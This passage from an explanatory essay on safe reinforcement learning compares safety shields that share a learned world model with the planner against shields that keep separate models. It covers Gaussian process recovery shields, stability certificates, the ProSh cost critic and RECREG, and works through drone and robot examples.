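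Like other learned shields, this one can block the exploration that would improve its model, for example if the untrained model classifies every state as unsafe. He et al. therefore left the shield off until the model's errors in predicting violations had levelled off, so the agent had no protection early in training. Their shield also lacks the formal guarantees of classical shields.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how accurate the shared model would need to be. The shield can use simulation to estimate the probability of staying safe for n steps to within ε if, in every state, the learned probability of any outcome differs from the true one by at most ε/n. For 20 steps and ε = 0.1, the permitted difference is 0.005. About 740 simulated runs then give the required estimate with 95% confidence. Further runs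 reduce the sampling error but don't correct the model. Goodall and Belardinelli call the accuracy requirement quite strong and suggest that meeting it in the states that matter for safety may be enough.

A more recent method, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), also uses the model's uncertainty. It learns the dynamics with Gaussian processes, statistical models that attach a margin of uncertainty to each prediction, usually narrow near recorded data and wide far from it. The policy trains on short simulated runs in this model, without a shield, because a simulated crash does no harm. The shield uses the same model to predict whether the robot could still recover after the policy's next action.

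The engineer supplies two things in advance: a simple backup controller and an invariant region, which the robot never leaves while this controller is in charge. The shield simulates the policy's action, followed by several steps of the backup controller. For each step t, the model predicts a mean μₜ and a covariance matrix Σₜ, which describes the uncertainty. The shield considers every state x with

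(x − μₜ)ᵀ Σₜ⁻¹ (x − μₜ) ≤ z²,

where a lower tolerance for risk requires a larger z. If the state is a single number with standard deviation σₜ, this is the interval from μₜ − zσₜ to μₜ + zσₜ. The shield allows the action if all these sets lie in the safe region and the last one lies in the invariant region. Otherwise the backup controller takes over.

Suppose a drone is flying towards a wall 10 metres away, and the tolerance is one in 100,000 per step, which makes z about 4.26. The model predicts that the drone will stop at 9 metres if it starts braking after the next action. With a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, the interval ends at 9.85 metres, so the shield allows the action. With 0.3 metres, it ends at 10.28 metres, past the wall, so the drone has to brake now. The prediction is the same in both cases, but the greater uncertainty makes the shield intervene sooner.

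Goodall and Belardinelli prove that if the robot starts in the invariant region and the tolerances for all steps add up to ε, the probability of a violation is at most ε. For example, 1,000 steps with a tolerance of 0.0001 each give a limit of 0.1. Because this limit covers all the steps together, a reckless learner can't exceed it by taking the same risk repeatedly, as at the four gaps. The proof covers any policy, but it assumes that the dynamics are smooth, the predictions roughly follow a normal distribution, and the model is well calibrated, meaning that, with high probability, its errors stay within a suitable multiple of its stated uncertainty.

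In all ten control tasks, the shielded agent committed no violations at the end of training, although some occurred earlier, before the model was well calibrated. The policy itself could still be unsafe without the shield. Caution sometimes reduced the agent's reward. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart moving at a set speed, the shielded agent earned 31 points on average, while a constrained-training method earned 152 but failed in 2% of episodes. In the most complex task, which used a simulated hopping robot with 11 state variables, the robot stayed upright and collected the full survival reward, but the shield overrode the learned policy at every step.

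Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that performance depends critically on the quality of the backup controller and the size of the invariant region. Designing the controller and region also requires knowledge of the dynamics. For the hopping robot, the backup controller came from a linear approximation of the simulator's physics. So although the planner and shield share a learned model, the guarantee also depends on the world model used in that design.

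### Why one error can defeat both

Suppose a delivery drone's planner and shield share a model that omits the gusts in one street. The planner chooses this street because it is short and appears safe. The shield checks the route with the same model, so the same error makes it miss the risk and let the drone fly into the gusts.

With two models, both usually have to be wrong for a crash to happen. If only the planner's model omits the gusts, the shield blocks the route. If only the shield's model omits them, a planner designed to avoid crashes chooses another street. Suppose each model has a 5% chance of missing a given hazard. If the errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.25%, compared with 5% for a shared model. In practice, errors are rarely independent. Two models built from the same flight log or by the same engineer may well have the same gap.

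Planning makes a shared error more dangerous because the planner searches for routes that look good in the model, including those whose risks it underestimates. If the model omits the gusts on a street, simulated drones never encounter them, so training in simulation reinforces the mistake. A model-free learner would at least lower its score for the street after a real crash. A real crash can also lead to an update of the shared model, which corrects both the planner and the shield, but only after the harm has occurred.

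Two models can also disagree, which may reveal an error before an accident. In the blocked grid, the agent's old plan conflicted with the shield's information about the obstacles, which triggered the search for a new route. When the planner and shield share a model, there is no second prediction to check the first against.

A model that represents its own uncertainty avoids part of the problem. If the drone has never flown near the street, a Gaussian process should give a wide margin there, and the shield will block the route even if the planner rates it highly. But the model can still be overconfident. Suppose the drone has made hundreds of calm flights up to a street corner, and gusts begin abruptly beyond the corner. A model that assumes smooth changes may predict calm air there too, with a narrow margin. The calibration condition excludes this case, but nobody can test the condition where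 there are no data.

Experiments on the game *Seaquest* show how a shared model changes the evidence for safety. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield read the oxygen reserve directly from the simulator, and the submarine never broke its rules. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) used one model, learned from the screen images, for both policy and shield. Their agent earned more reward than the comparison methods and had a low violation rate, but its guarantee holds only if the learned model is accurate enough. The two experiments used different rules, so the difference in violations isn't due to the shared model alone.

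### An agent that certifies its own policy

A planner can also check its policies before using them, without a separate shield. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues improved policies safely by deriving stability certificates from a statistical model of the dynamics. A stability certificate is a proof that a system starting anywhere in a certain region will return to a resting point, as when a controller brings a tilted pole back upright.

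Such a proof usually uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is lowest at the resting point and falls at every step elsewhere. When the dynamics are uncertain, the agent has to show that this quantity falls for every next state within the model's margin of error. If the true next state lies outside that margin, the proof may not hold. The calibration condition in Goodall and Belardinelli's Gaussian process theorem comes from this earlier work.

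Unlike a shield's theorem, such a certificate covers only one policy, so the agent needs a new certificate whenever its policy changes. The agent also has no other component to stop it if its model is wrong.

Goodall and Belardinelli, in their paper on Gaussian processes, describe several ways later methods use learned models. Koller and colleagues (2018) restricted the agent to control sequences that a Gaussian process model predicts will keep it within its limits with high probability. Cheng and colleagues (2019) and Zhao and colleagues (2023) instead combined such a model with a filter on the policy's actions. The filter again separates choosing an action from approving it, but approval still depends on a learned model.

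### A shield without a transition model

*ProSh* (2025) uses no transition model. Its shield uses a cost critic that learns from experience to estimate the lowest total cost the agent can still achieve after each action. The agent starts with a budget for expected cost, and its policy divides this budget among the possible actions. If the policy's expected cost would exceed the budget, the shield shifts some probability to the action with the lowest estimated cost. Suppose the budget is 0.1, and the critic's estimates are 0.3 for a short cut and 0 for the long way round. The shield then lets an agent that would always choose the short cut take it only one time in three.

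The theorem in *ProSh* limits the expected cost to

x₀ + 2Δ / (1 − γ),

where x₀ is the initial budget, γ is the discount factor for costs, and Δ is the critic's largest error for any state and action. The budget must be large enough to cover the lowest cost that the critic considers achievable. With γ = 0.99, an error of only 0.05 adds 10 to the limit, which would double the limit of 10 used in four of the six experiments. To add no more than 1, the error would have to be at most 0.005. Small errors matter so much because they can recur at every step.

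In general, nobody can calculate Δ during training, because that would require the true minimum cost for every state and action. The paper lists several cases in which the error tends to zero, such as when the scores are kept in a table and there is enough exploration, but the critic needs experience first. The error can be large on a street the drone has never entered, even if the critic's estimates are good everywhere else.

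The theorem also limits the average cost, not the probability of a catastrophe. If a crash has a cost of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, a crash after 500 steps counts for less than 0.007. An agent can therefore stay within its cost budget and still be likely to crash eventually.

In the experiments, *ProSh* kept the cost under its limit throughout training in two tasks with a speed limit, and after a short initial phase in two tasks that required driving in circles. In two tasks with hazards on the way to a goal, the average cost stayed below the limit, but the method is classed as unsafe in the paper for one of them, and in the other the spread across runs extended above the limit. Each task had only three runs. The results suggest that the critic was accurate enough for most of these tasks but do not show how large Δ was.

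### Is a critic a world model under another name?

A critic can do one of the jobs of a world model. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli demonstrate this with a theorem that, like the one for Gaussian processes, covers any task policy and adds up the tolerances for each step. The shield only has to determine whether the risk of an action, followed by a backup policy, stays below the step's tolerance. It can calculate the risk from known transition probabilities, estimate those probabilities first, or learn the risk directly with a critic. The critic approximates

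Qᵢ(s, a) = E[max{C(s′), Qᵢ₊₁(s′, a′)}],

where C(s′) is 1 if the next state s′ is unsafe and 0 otherwise, a′ is the backup policy's action, and i counts the steps towards the horizon. With a transition model, the software can calculate this average. Without one, it adjusts Q a little after every real step. If the drone crashes on one in ten flights north and is safe afterwards, both methods arrive at 0.1 in the long run.

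They offer very different guarantees before then. With known probabilities, the guarantee holds from the first step. With estimated probabilities, the agent has to try every action in every state about

(H/ε′)² · |S| · ln(|A||S|/δ)

times, up to a constant factor. Here H is the horizon, ε′ the permitted error in the risk, δ the permitted probability of failure, and |S| and |A| the numbers of states and actions. For 100 states, five actions, a horizon of 10, ε′ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is more than 900 million trials of each action in each state. The critic has a guarantee only in the limit of endless learning. These bounds are very pessimistic. In most of the small environments that Goodall and Belardinelli tested, the agents reached the required level of safety in practice.

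Even so, a critic doesn't represent what the environment may do, so it isn't a world model in that sense. Like the learner's scores, its estimates contain no information about what causes the harm. This matters when the specification changes. If the city closes a street to drones, an engineer with a transition model can add the rule and recompute the shield. A critic has to learn the new costs from new flights, unless someone can relabel old flight data.

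Errors in a critic are also harder to detect. One rise of three litres proves that a tank model with a maximum of two is wrong, but one crash is compatible with any risk above zero, so it takes many flights to show that a critic's estimate of 0.1 is too low. The common failure can also occur with a critic, even though there is no shared model. In *ProSh*, the policy and the cost critic train on the same stored experience, so if that experience includes no flights through the gusty street, both lack information about it.

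### When is sharing worth the risk?

A shield with its own model may catch the planner's errors. That model can also be small enough for an engineer to inspect, like the 602 positions of the hot-water tank, while Dreamer's model is a set of neural networks without readable rules. A fixed shield also works with any learner. A shared model changes as the learner collects data, so earlier evidence that it was well calibrated may no longer apply.

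Sharing a model saves the work of building a second one and makes use of all the data. The agent collects most of its data where it spends most of its time, so the model tends to become accurate in the situations the shield judges most often. As a learned model's uncertainty shrinks, the shield can allow more actions and make fewer needless interventions, whereas a hand-written worst-case model stays as cautious as it was at the start.

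However, a shield can intervene less often without sharing the learner's model. An engineer could train a separate model for the shield, though this would require additional data. The number of interventions also depends on how the shield uses its model. The latent shield simulates the learner's policy, so it may block an action from which a careful backup policy could easily recover. The Gaussian process shield of Goodall and Belardinelli and the shield in *RECREG* avoid this by simulating the backup policy after the first action.

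If engineers can write a faithful abstraction and an accident would be serious, giving the shield a separate model is worth the duplication. The planner can still use the shield's model to find better routes, as long as the planner's data can't make the shield more permissive. If the only input is a camera image, a faithful abstraction may be impossible to write, and a learned model may be the only option. Engineers can limit the damage from an error shared by the planner and the shield by keeping the backup controller and its invariant region independent of the learned model. They can also test the model's calibration on flights that the planner did not choose.
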